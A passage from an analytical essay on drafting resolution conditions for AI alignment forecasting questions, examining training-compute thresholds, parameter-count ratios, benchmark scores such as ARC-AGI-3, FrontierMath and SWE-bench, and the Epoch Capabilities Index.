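The threshold is "at least" 10²⁷, so a result of exactly 10²⁷ counts. A direct statement from the developer takes priority over Epoch's estimate. This order makes sense if developers know best, but the question has no rule for which compute to count. A developer that leaves out reinforcement learning could announce 8.4 × 10²⁶ for the model in the example above, and that figure would override an Epoch estimate of 1.04 × 10²⁷.

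Epoch's confidence ratings don't affect how the question resolves. A "Speculative" estimate of 1.0 × 10²⁷ would resolve it Yes, even though the estimate's 90% range runs from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁸. Ignoring the ratings makes resolution simple and is defensible for a question about the state of the industry. It's riskier for an alignment question, because M could then be tested on a model far below the intended level.

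The model's field doesn't matter either, so an image generator could resolve the question Yes.

The model must be published on or before 31 May 2027. If a developer finished a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in May and published the model in June, the run would not count, although the question's title is about training. If Epoch publishes its compute figure after the model comes out, the administrators backdate the answer to the model's publication date and don't score forecasts made after that date. Without this rule, forecasters could wait until a very large model came out and then collect points for near-certain forecasts before Epoch published its figure.

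An alignment question could copy the backdating rule, but it needs to allow more time before it resolves. If a model comes out in December 2028 and its compute estimate follows in April 2029, somebody still has to test M on it. The drafter should set one deadline for the model's release and a later one for the test result.

Under the fallback rule, if there is no developer statement and Epoch has stopped publishing estimates, the RAND team will consult experts or other research organisations. But if Epoch still publishes estimates and has none for the model in question, the administrators wait, with no time limit. This will probably come up, since no closed release from 2026 had a compute figure in Costa's audit. Setting a time limit, after which the administrators would consult the same alternative sources, would fix this.

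The last clause voids the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known model at the time was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if that estimate were rated "Confident", there would be a 15% chance that the true figure was above 10²⁷. RAND wants to forecast the first crossing, so an earlier one invalidates its question. An alignment question can usually remain valid, because the drafter can specify "the first qualifying model published after this question opens". The question is then unaffected if an older model turns out to have exceeded the threshold.

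The question is due to close on 1 June 2027. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so its estimates did not yet support a Yes. Less formal guesses are higher. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong discussion, a commentator gives a figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for an Anthropic model that is "probably Mythos 5". Under RAND's rules, a guess like this doesn't count while Epoch is still publishing estimates. A developer may therefore have passed the threshold already, even if there is no evidence that could resolve the question.

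### A question that lost its source

An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It opened in February 2024, and its 32 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025.

Metaculus gave no reason on the question itself, but the likely reason is the repeal of Executive Order 14110. The order, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. Ansari dates its revocation to January 2025. Without the order, the government had no obvious way to make the finding that the question required.

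The forecasters may well have been right about the compute, since some recent models had probably crossed 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2025, according to the RAND question's background text. A question about the compute itself would probably have resolved Yes, but no one was scored on the question about the government's finding. If an alignment question had used that finding as its condition, the forecasts about the alignment method would have gone unscored too, for a reason unrelated to the models or the method. A fallback to Epoch's estimates would have prevented this.

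### Why a fixed line changes its meaning

A fixed compute threshold that only one or two exceptional models meet when a question opens may be met by ordinary models by the time it closes. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. If the largest runs continued to grow at that pace from Grok 4's level in July 2025, they would reach about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by January 2029, the deadline in the running example. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would then have used about 1/140 of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI also projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

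A model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, though it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Before about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining (the first, long phase of learning from text) than in later training. Researchers then found ways to scale up the later training, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with the new techniques gives about the same result as spending $200 million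 and $2 million without them.

OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, it didn't because that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had under pressure from competitors. The comparison covers only the final training runs. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, so counting them could reverse the order of the two models.

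If a question had set its training compute threshold between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, GPT-4.5 would have met the condition and GPT-5, the stronger model, would have missed it. Extrapolating from earlier models could also mislead a drafter. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of previous GPT releases. If a drafter had chosen 10²⁷ FLOP to mean "a model like GPT-5", GPT-5 itself would not have met the condition.

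GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. According to Epoch, in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster, but those runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other developers.

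Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more compute again, because developers could not keep scaling up the later phase of training so quickly for much more than a year. The estimate of almost 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra fits that expectation. If training compute is growing again, a FLOP threshold may sort models by ability better than it did in 2025. But another technique could break the link between compute and ability again before 2029.

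Estimates of algorithmic efficiency (how much performance a given amount of compute yields) vary widely. Epoch's estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning techniques rests on limited data and depends on the benchmark. The LessWrong discussion estimates a threefold gain from activating only one in eight of a model's parameters and a sixfold gain from activating one in thirty, but it is unclear how much of this gain remains when training data runs short. These figures concern different techniques and can't simply be multiplied.

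The uncertainty matters because the gains accumulate over the life of a question. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP after t years is equivalent to a run of 10²⁷ × gᵗ FLOP at the starting date's efficiency. Between October 2026 and January 2029, t is about 2.25, so the multiplier gᵗ is about 5 if efficiency doubles each year, 12 if it triples and 180 if it grows tenfold. Forecasters who agree about M but disagree about g will therefore have quite different models in mind.

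Efficiency gains affect a threshold set relative to a known model just as much, and the baseline is uncertain too. Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* asks when the public will be able to download a model trained with various multiples of GPT-4's compute. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, based on second-hand reports. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Internazionale, then "ten times GPT-4" means 2.1 × 10²⁶, with a 90% range from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 6.5 × 10²⁷. Writing the threshold as a number of FLOP removes the uncertainty about the baseline, but not the effect of efficiency gains. A short deadline limits that effect, and if the claim is about ability, the drafter can add a second clause based on a test.

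Efficiency gains matter less when the claim is about training itself, such as whether M persists after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Even then, a more efficient method might change the model more per FLOP.

### Size as a scale index

A question can avoid a fixed FLOP threshold by comparing a large model with a small one. LT30, from McCaslin and colleagues, compares the largest public model of 2030 with a similar model at most a tenth its size, measured by parameter count. Efficiency gains distort the comparison less if both models come from the same developer and period, since both benefit from the same techniques.

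Developers of closed models often keep their parameter counts private. *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong discussion, contains guesses based on the hardware that each model probably runs on: 300 to 900 billion parameters for GPT-5, 3 trillion for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 10 trillion for Mythos. By these numbers, Opus 4 is between 3.3 and 10 times as large as GPT-5, so the pair would qualify for LT30 only if GPT-5 were at the bottom of its range. It is also uncertain which model is the largest, and nobody can look for a smaller model to pair with it until that is known.

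A ratio of two estimates also combines their errors. If the errors in the two parameter counts are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.2 in log₁₀ terms, the error in the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.28. If the estimated ratio is exactly 10, the true ratio is then as likely to be below 10 as above it. The drafter needs an estimated ratio of 20 to be about 86% sure that the true ratio is at least 10.

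"Parameter count" can mean a model's total parameters or only those active for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters that activates one in thirty uses about 333 billion for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion. The first model is about 25 times as large by total parameters but smaller by active parameters. Total parameters are a better guide to how much a model can store, and active parameters to how much computation it does per token, so the drafter has to pick the count that fits the suspected cause.

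Requiring published parameter counts for both models would make LT30 easy to resolve, but in practice it would restrict the question mostly to open-weight families such as Qwen2.5, which Canale used. The comparison would be cleaner, because models in a family share much of their design and training. But the largest model in the question might be much smaller than the largest closed model of 2030, and a forecaster would need separate evidence to judge whether the same trend holds for that closed model.

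## Benchmark scores as conditions

Developers that keep training compute and parameter counts private still publish benchmark scores, usually on the day a model comes out. Outside organisations can also run many benchmarks through the interface customers use, without seeing the model's parameters. The platform's staff can check a score quickly and easily by comparing one number with the threshold. A score also measures ability more directly than a FLOP count does. For example, a threshold on a coding test could have picked out GPT-5, which a compute threshold missed.

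For these reasons, a benchmark is often the best measure available. Many of the problems arise because a condition specifies only a test and a percentage.

### What a percentage leaves open

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the organisation behind the benchmark published the model's results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores on the Semi-Private set, from six levels of reasoning effort on two harnesses:

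| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Whether Astra meets a condition of "at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3" depends on the harness, which the condition doesn't specify. Astra meets it at every effort level on the Provider Adapter harness and at none on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction.

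The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. This difference doesn't matter for a threshold of 80%, but it does for 60%, because on the Standard harness only the maximum setting reaches 60%. More effort doesn't always raise the score. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, and on the Provider Adapter it scored slightly higher at high effort than at max. "At any published setting" is therefore safer wording than "at the highest setting".

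Scores on the Standard harness are low because it discards some of the model's earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how, after each move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which then had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

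OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it reasonably argues that its own products use these settings. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it applies the same conditions to all developers' models, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now reports both results.

For an alignment question, the choice between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter depends on why method M might fail. If the worry is that a model can plan over many steps, the Provider Adapter is better, because users will have that ability as soon as the product does. A condition based on the Standard harness might take effect only months later. However, each developer's adapter will be somewhat different, so the Standard harness is better if the question compares models from several developers.

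The percentage also needs a definition. A score on ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions the model used with a human baseline, the median number among people who completed the level. It is not the share of games won. People can solve all of the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A drafter who chose 80% to mean "not quite as good as a person" would have set the threshold well above the average person's score.

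Most benchmarks also have a public part and a private part. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official headline result. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, so the private part is usually the better basis for a condition. The choice also affects who can verify the result. On its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize runs and verifies the results on the semi-private sets of the two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The other results are self-reported scores on public sets.

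Results from a developer and an outside evaluator can differ even when both are honest. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's FrontierMath results for earlier models differed from Epoch's: a stronger harness, more inference-time compute, and a different subset of problems. OpenAI also rounds GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score of 97.6% to 98%, so a question with a 98% threshold would resolve differently depending on the source.

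OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and can see part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. This is the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped, and Epoch does not consider the difference statistically significant. A drafter who still wants to exclude the shared problems can base the condition on the held-out ones, but each of those 20 would be worth five percentage points.

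Finally, the condition should name the evaluator's own page as its source and exclude news reports. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself in its launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large gain.

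With these gaps filled, the first half of the running example could read:

> If, before 1 January 2029, ARC Prize publishes a score of at least 80.0% on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set for a general-purpose model, from a run that ARC Prize carried out on its Standard harness at any reasoning setting, ...

This condition is longer than "80% on ARC-AGI-3", but two people who read it on the day of the Astra results would both have answered No.

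### Luck near the threshold

A model that gets a question right on one run may get it wrong on the next, and a different set of equally hard questions would have given a different score. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n independent problems, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

FrontierMath Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of which are public. Published scores normally cover only the 41 private ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. For a model with a true solve rate of 90%, the standard error of such a score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 41), or about 4.7 percentage points.

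To score at least 90% on 41 problems, a model has to solve 37. These are its chances of doing so in a single run:

| True success rate | Chance of scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7% |
| 85% | 24% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 95% |

A single run distinguishes a model at 80% from one at 95%, but it is weak evidence about scores in between. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That is 36 of 41 problems, and one more correct answer would have met a 90% condition.

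Repeated runs reduce only part of this error. Costa distinguishes performance on a fixed set of problems from performance on the wider population of problems that the set represents. Suppose a model always solves 33 of the 41 problems and solves each of the other 8 half the time, for an average of 37. Its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, and averaging four runs reduces this to 1.7. But if the drafter cares about research mathematics in general, the choice of problems adds error that more runs on the same problems don't reduce.

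The condition must also specify how to combine the runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the ChatGPT website and one on Epoch's usual harness. Each run solved 6 of 48 problems (13%), but not all the same ones, and 8 problems (17%) were solved at least once. The 17% figure is the pass@2 score, where pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A condition of "at least 15%" is met under pass@2, but not by either run alone or by their average.

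The drafter can also add a margin, for example by requiring a score of at least 90% when the alignment claim concerns models with a true rate above 80%. A model exactly at 80% then has only a 7% chance of meeting the condition, but a model with a true rate of 90% would miss it 39% of the time. The margin makes sense when a false trigger is worse than a delay, as it usually is if somebody has to run an expensive test of M on the model.

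The margin gives less protection against lucky scores when evaluators test many models or settings. A model with a true rate of 85% has a 24% chance of reaching 90% in one run. If the evaluator publishes six independent runs at different settings, all with the same true rate, the chance that at least one reaches 90% is 81%. In practice the runs share the same problems, so the chance is lower, but the condition still favours models tested many times. A drafter who writes "at any published setting" should therefore set the threshold a little higher.

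Technical errors can lower a model's benchmark score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the earlier version of Tier 4, such errors stopped 3 of the 48 attempts, even after at least ten retries each. Epoch AI marked those attempts wrong and published a score of 19%, with a standard error of 6 points. The model would have scored 25% if it had solved all three, so the errors could have determined whether it met a 20% threshold. The condition can exclude any result where failed attempts could have changed whether the model met the threshold, and use a later run without technical errors instead.

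### Saturation

A simple model from the theory of testing shows why scores flatten near the top. Let θ be the model's ability and b the difficulty of the problems, all of them equally hard. The expected score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

which gives θ − b = ln(s / (1 − s)). On 41 problems, the step from 20 to 21 correct answers corresponds to a gain in ability of 0.10 on this scale. The step from 39 to 40 corresponds to a gain of 0.72, more than seven times as much. Near the top, then, a large gain in ability moves the score very little, and one lucky answer greatly changes the estimate of ability. After a perfect score, the formula gives no upper limit for θ at all.

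Real problems are not equally hard. The last few may be much harder than the rest, or there may be something wrong with them. If a share w of the answer key is faulty, the expected score becomes

s = (1 − w) × a + w × g

where a is the share of sound problems that the model solves and g is the share of faulty ones on which its answer happens to match the key. If g is zero, even a perfect solver can score only 1 − w. When Epoch AI revised Tier 4 in June 2026, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If a correct answer would have failed on all 19, the old test had a ceiling of 62%. The real ceiling was probably higher, since not every error need have made the problem unsolvable, but a condition of 90% on the old version may well have been impossible for an honest solver to meet.

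Outsiders can easily mistake such a ceiling for a limit on the models' ability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published before the revision, reported that GPT-5 failed in 100 more attempts at each of ten of the problems it had not solved in 32. Even when Epoch pooled its runs of many models, the share of problems solved at least once seemed likely to level off below 70%. Some of the unsolved problems were certainly too hard for the models of the time, but others may have had wrong answers in the key, given how many errors Epoch later found.

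A threshold in the middle of the range avoids most of this. The score responds most to changes in ability there, no plausible number of faulty answers makes the threshold unreachable, and an error of one or two problems matters least. If the share of faulty problems is known, the middle is half the highest achievable score, or about 31% when the ceiling is 62%.

Leading models can move through the middle range of a benchmark's scores very quickly, though. When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports 31% in January 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the revised test in June. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier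 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of static visual puzzles, has no single saturation date because entrants work under different limits. In late 2025, ARC Prize reported 24% for the winner of its Kaggle contest, at $0.20 per task, and 37.6% for the best verified commercial model, at $2.20 per task. A system that repeatedly refined a commercial model's answers reached 54%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* for 2026 sets a target of 85% within Kaggle's efficiency limits, so commercial models could saturate the benchmark while the contest remains open. The official contest will not use ARC-AGI-2 after 2026.

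| Benchmark | Launch | Later best scores | Launch to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 31% (January 2026), 88% (June 2026, revised test), 97.6% (September 2026, revised test) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 37.6% for a commercial model and 54% for a refinement system (late 2025) | More than 8 months |

A benchmark can also be saturated on one harness and useful on another. For example, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model on the Provider Adapter harness, but Astra scores near the middle of the range on the Standard harness.

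If scores rise as fast as they have on Tier 4, a benchmark on which the best models now score 5% could be saturated by the end of 2027, a year before the running example's deadline. Setting a high threshold on a test where models already score in the middle of the range would not solve this, because it brings back the problems at the ceiling. The drafter can shorten the deadline, choose a test on which current models score close to zero, or use an index that combines benchmarks.

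### Corrections to an open question's benchmark

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It said in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that most of the flags were probably valid and that it would publish new scores after human review. Epoch AI released the revised version, v2, on 12 June, having corrected 135 problems and removed 12 across all tiers, together 42% of the original 350.

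Suppose an open question has the condition "a model scores at least 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4". GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the old version, or 38%. If it had solved none of the seven problems that Epoch removed, the same answers would score 18 out of 41, or 44%. If the corrections also showed that it had been right on three more problems, its score would be 21 out of 41, or 51%, and it would meet the condition without the model having changed.

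A condition that names v1 avoids this, but a new model may never get a v1 score because Epoch now labels that version "old" and has moved on to v2. Forecasters would then have to guess whether anyone will run the outdated test. In the month between the May announcement and the June release, people knew that many of the problems were faulty but had no corrected scores. A platform that resolved the question during that month would have used an answer key that Epoch no longer trusted.

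Small corrections can also matter. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grading of one Tier 4 problem and gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. It also corrected an error in the statement of a second problem and reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Each of the 48 problems is worth 2.1 percentage points, so GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 31% with 15 correct answers, would have scored 29% with 14. A threshold of 30% therefore needs a rule on whether the first published score or the corrected score counts. The first published score is final sooner, but the corrected score is more likely to be right. For an alignment question that will take months to resolve anyway, it makes sense to use the corrected score on a fixed date, perhaps 90 days after first publication.

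### When a developer gives up on a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source software. The model is given the report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI, which created this version, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision with an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

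The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks they examined. Some tests required details that no one could have known from the task description. For example, one task's hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for fixes to several bugs when the description mentions only one.

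Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% were faulty, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. A model that writes correct code but can't guess what the hidden tests require would score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To reach 85%, a model would have had to pass some of the faulty tasks, even though a question with that threshold might have seemed to require only a modest continuation of the trend.

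GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. Models could do that if they had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of them. On one of the 31 tasks, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task didn't specify, and attributed it to a later release of the software. Near the ceiling, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory of the answers rather than better programming.

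The outcome of an open question about SWE-bench Verified depends on who has to publish the score. If a score from any developer or outside evaluator counts, the question can still resolve Yes, though it is doubtful what the score measures. If only OpenAI's own figure counts, the question will probably resolve No, whatever OpenAI's models can do. An alignment question that used OpenAI's figure as its condition would then be void.

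OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way. Within eight months, the leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents, with a final human check, found 200 faulty tasks, and engineers in a separate review found 249.

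If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at most 66% to 73% are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include at least 8 to 14 percentage points from passes on broken tasks. This may be partly because some faults make tasks easier. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Because overly strict tests lower the score and lenient ones raise it, the drafter can't correct for the faults by subtracting a fixed amount. Even a threshold in the middle of the range is unreliable on such a benchmark.

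A condition of "at least 80% on SWE-bench Pro" would still have resolved Yes, because the score stood despite OpenAI's retraction. A question whose fallback was "the coding benchmark that OpenAI currently recommends" would have switched to SWE-bench Pro in February and had no benchmark to switch to in July. It would also have kept the same threshold while moving from a test on which models scored about 80% to a much harder one.

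Translating a threshold from one test to another is difficult even when models have scores on both. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope between the two tests was 0.98 in log-odds, the ln(s / (1 − s)) used above, which is consistent with a uniform shift. In raw percentages the slope was 1.31, so differences between models were larger on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The threshold a drafter calculates therefore depends on the scale. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a uniform shift would require about 23 models with scores on both tests, and few pairs of benchmarks have that many.

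### Conditions that have become empty

A condition is empty when so many systems meet it that meeting it no longer indicates capability. The question-answering condition in CX70, the question on aligned AGI from McCaslin and colleagues, is becoming empty. It requires an average of 90% on MMLU. The question's background gives 43.9% for the largest GPT-3 model, and random guessing would earn 25%, so 90% must have seemed demanding. Leading models have averaged around or above 90% since 2024, but nobody would call the 2024 models AGI on this evidence.

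The APPS clause, which counts only the model's first answer, is less clear. For comparison, the question cites DeepMind's AlphaCode, which in 2022 solved 9.66% of the interview-level problems with five answers allowed. Today's best models would probably do far better, but developers have turned to newer coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified, so somebody may have to run APPS to resolve the question.

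The 75% minimum in every subject is also a problem because each subject has only 100 to 200 questions. If the answer key for a 100-question subject had 26 wrong answers, a system that answered every question correctly would score only 74%. CX70 would then resolve Yes, meaning that no aligned AGI exists, because of errors in one subject's answer key.

If the key is sound and someone runs APPS, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the panel and the survey of safety researchers, and so about whether experts will come to trust some system at roughly today's level. That system could be a small, old, thoroughly studied model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that experts will trust such a model by 2070, but only a 50% chance that they will trust a real AGI. The correct forecast for CX70 is then 10%, while the claim it was meant to express, that aligned AGI does not exist, should have a probability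 of at least 50%.

HP27a, another question from the same set, has a benchmark requirement that was met almost from the start. Its author imagined a great technical feat by 2027, such as a clever approach that avoids the alignment problem. One way for the question to resolve Yes requires a system that matches the best performance of 2023 on any one of three benchmarks: SuperGLUE for language, Atari57 for video games or MS COCO for recognising objects in pictures. Whichever system held the record on one of these at the end of 2023 meets that requirement by definition.

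The same system must also use a method that a panel of alignment researchers considers free of substantial alignment problems, both now and if scaled up. A program that draws boxes around cars and dogs can easily meet the condition for now. The difficulty is all in the "if scaled up" condition, because the panel has to imagine the capable system that the benchmark was supposed to ensure. One possible justification for the low threshold is that a new approach to alignment might first appear in a modest system, which a high bar would exclude. But then it would be clearer to drop the benchmark and ask the panel directly.

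A third question, HS30b, sets stricter MMLU thresholds of at least 85% in every subject and 95% on average by 2030. The higher average leaves less room for errors in the answer key. If more than 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a system can reach 95% only by reproducing some of the errors. HS30b also requires the same system to learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge well within 100 hours of practice, and to earn its developers at least $100 million or provide comparable value. The revenue condition is the most durable of the three. It doesn't measure ability directly, but it can't saturate as a test does, and it excludes small research models that could otherwise meet an old benchmark threshold when the result no longer mattered.

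## Combined capability indices as conditions

A combined index turns a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so it can remain useful after any single benchmark saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. An index suits a question with a 2029 deadline, such as the running example, because it may still exist when today's tests are no longer useful.

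### How the index joins benchmarks together

The method rests on one equation:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

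On a benchmark with α = 2, a model 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, a model 2 units above should score 98%, and a model 3 units above should score 99.8%. The first unit adds 38 percentage points, while the third adds less than 2. A nearly saturated benchmark is therefore of little use for estimating C.

The index gets around this by linking benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a newer model scores 88% on the same benchmark and 50% on a hard one. If both slopes are 2, the newer model is 1 unit above the old one, and the hard benchmark is 1 unit harder than the easy one. A third model that is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 88% is therefore 2 units above the old model, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

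Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the estimates rely heavily on the chaining. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

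One check on the index compared it with METR's time horizons. A line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, fitted on about 60% of the models, had an R² of 0.85 on the rest. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median R² was 0.62. This is decent evidence that the index measures something beyond the individual benchmarks, but it is weaker than it looks because capability and time horizons both rise over time, and any two rising series will correlate.

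### A scale without a zero or a unit

The predicted score depends only on α(C − D), so many sets of values fit the same data equally well. With α = 2, C = 3 and D = 2, the predicted score is 88%. It is also 88% with α = 1, C = 6 and D = 4, or with α = 2, C = 13 and D = 12. A capability of 3 is therefore meaningful only once the scale has a fixed zero and unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

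The published index uses two models instead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and places every other model relative to them:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the paper's units, so growth of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. Epoch AI estimates growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

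Revising the estimate for an anchor model can change other models' scores. Suppose a new model has C = 3.15 and therefore an ECI of 161.9. New test results then raise the estimate for GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.67, and nothing else changes. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the new model drops to 161.2. It would have met a threshold of 161.5 before the update but not after, even though nobody retested it.

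### Scores that change between editions

Epoch AI fits the whole index again whenever it adds data. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores may "shift slightly" even for models with no new results. How slight the shifts are can be seen by comparing two editions from 2026, one published in July and the other based on data from 1 September:

| Model | July | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 | 162.48 | +1.48 |
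| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 161.71 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.27 | 157.73 | −0.54 |
| Muse Spark | 154.57 | 152.56 | −2.01 |

When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April, Tech Jack Solutions reported a score of 159. The model was below 161.5 in the July edition of Epoch AI's index but reached that threshold in the September edition, where its score rounds to 162. If a question had asked about the first model to reach 161.5, GPT-5.5 Pro would have become the answer months after its release, perhaps when somebody was already testing method M on a later model.

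Rankings also change. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Claude Fable 5 was behind by July and ahead again by September.

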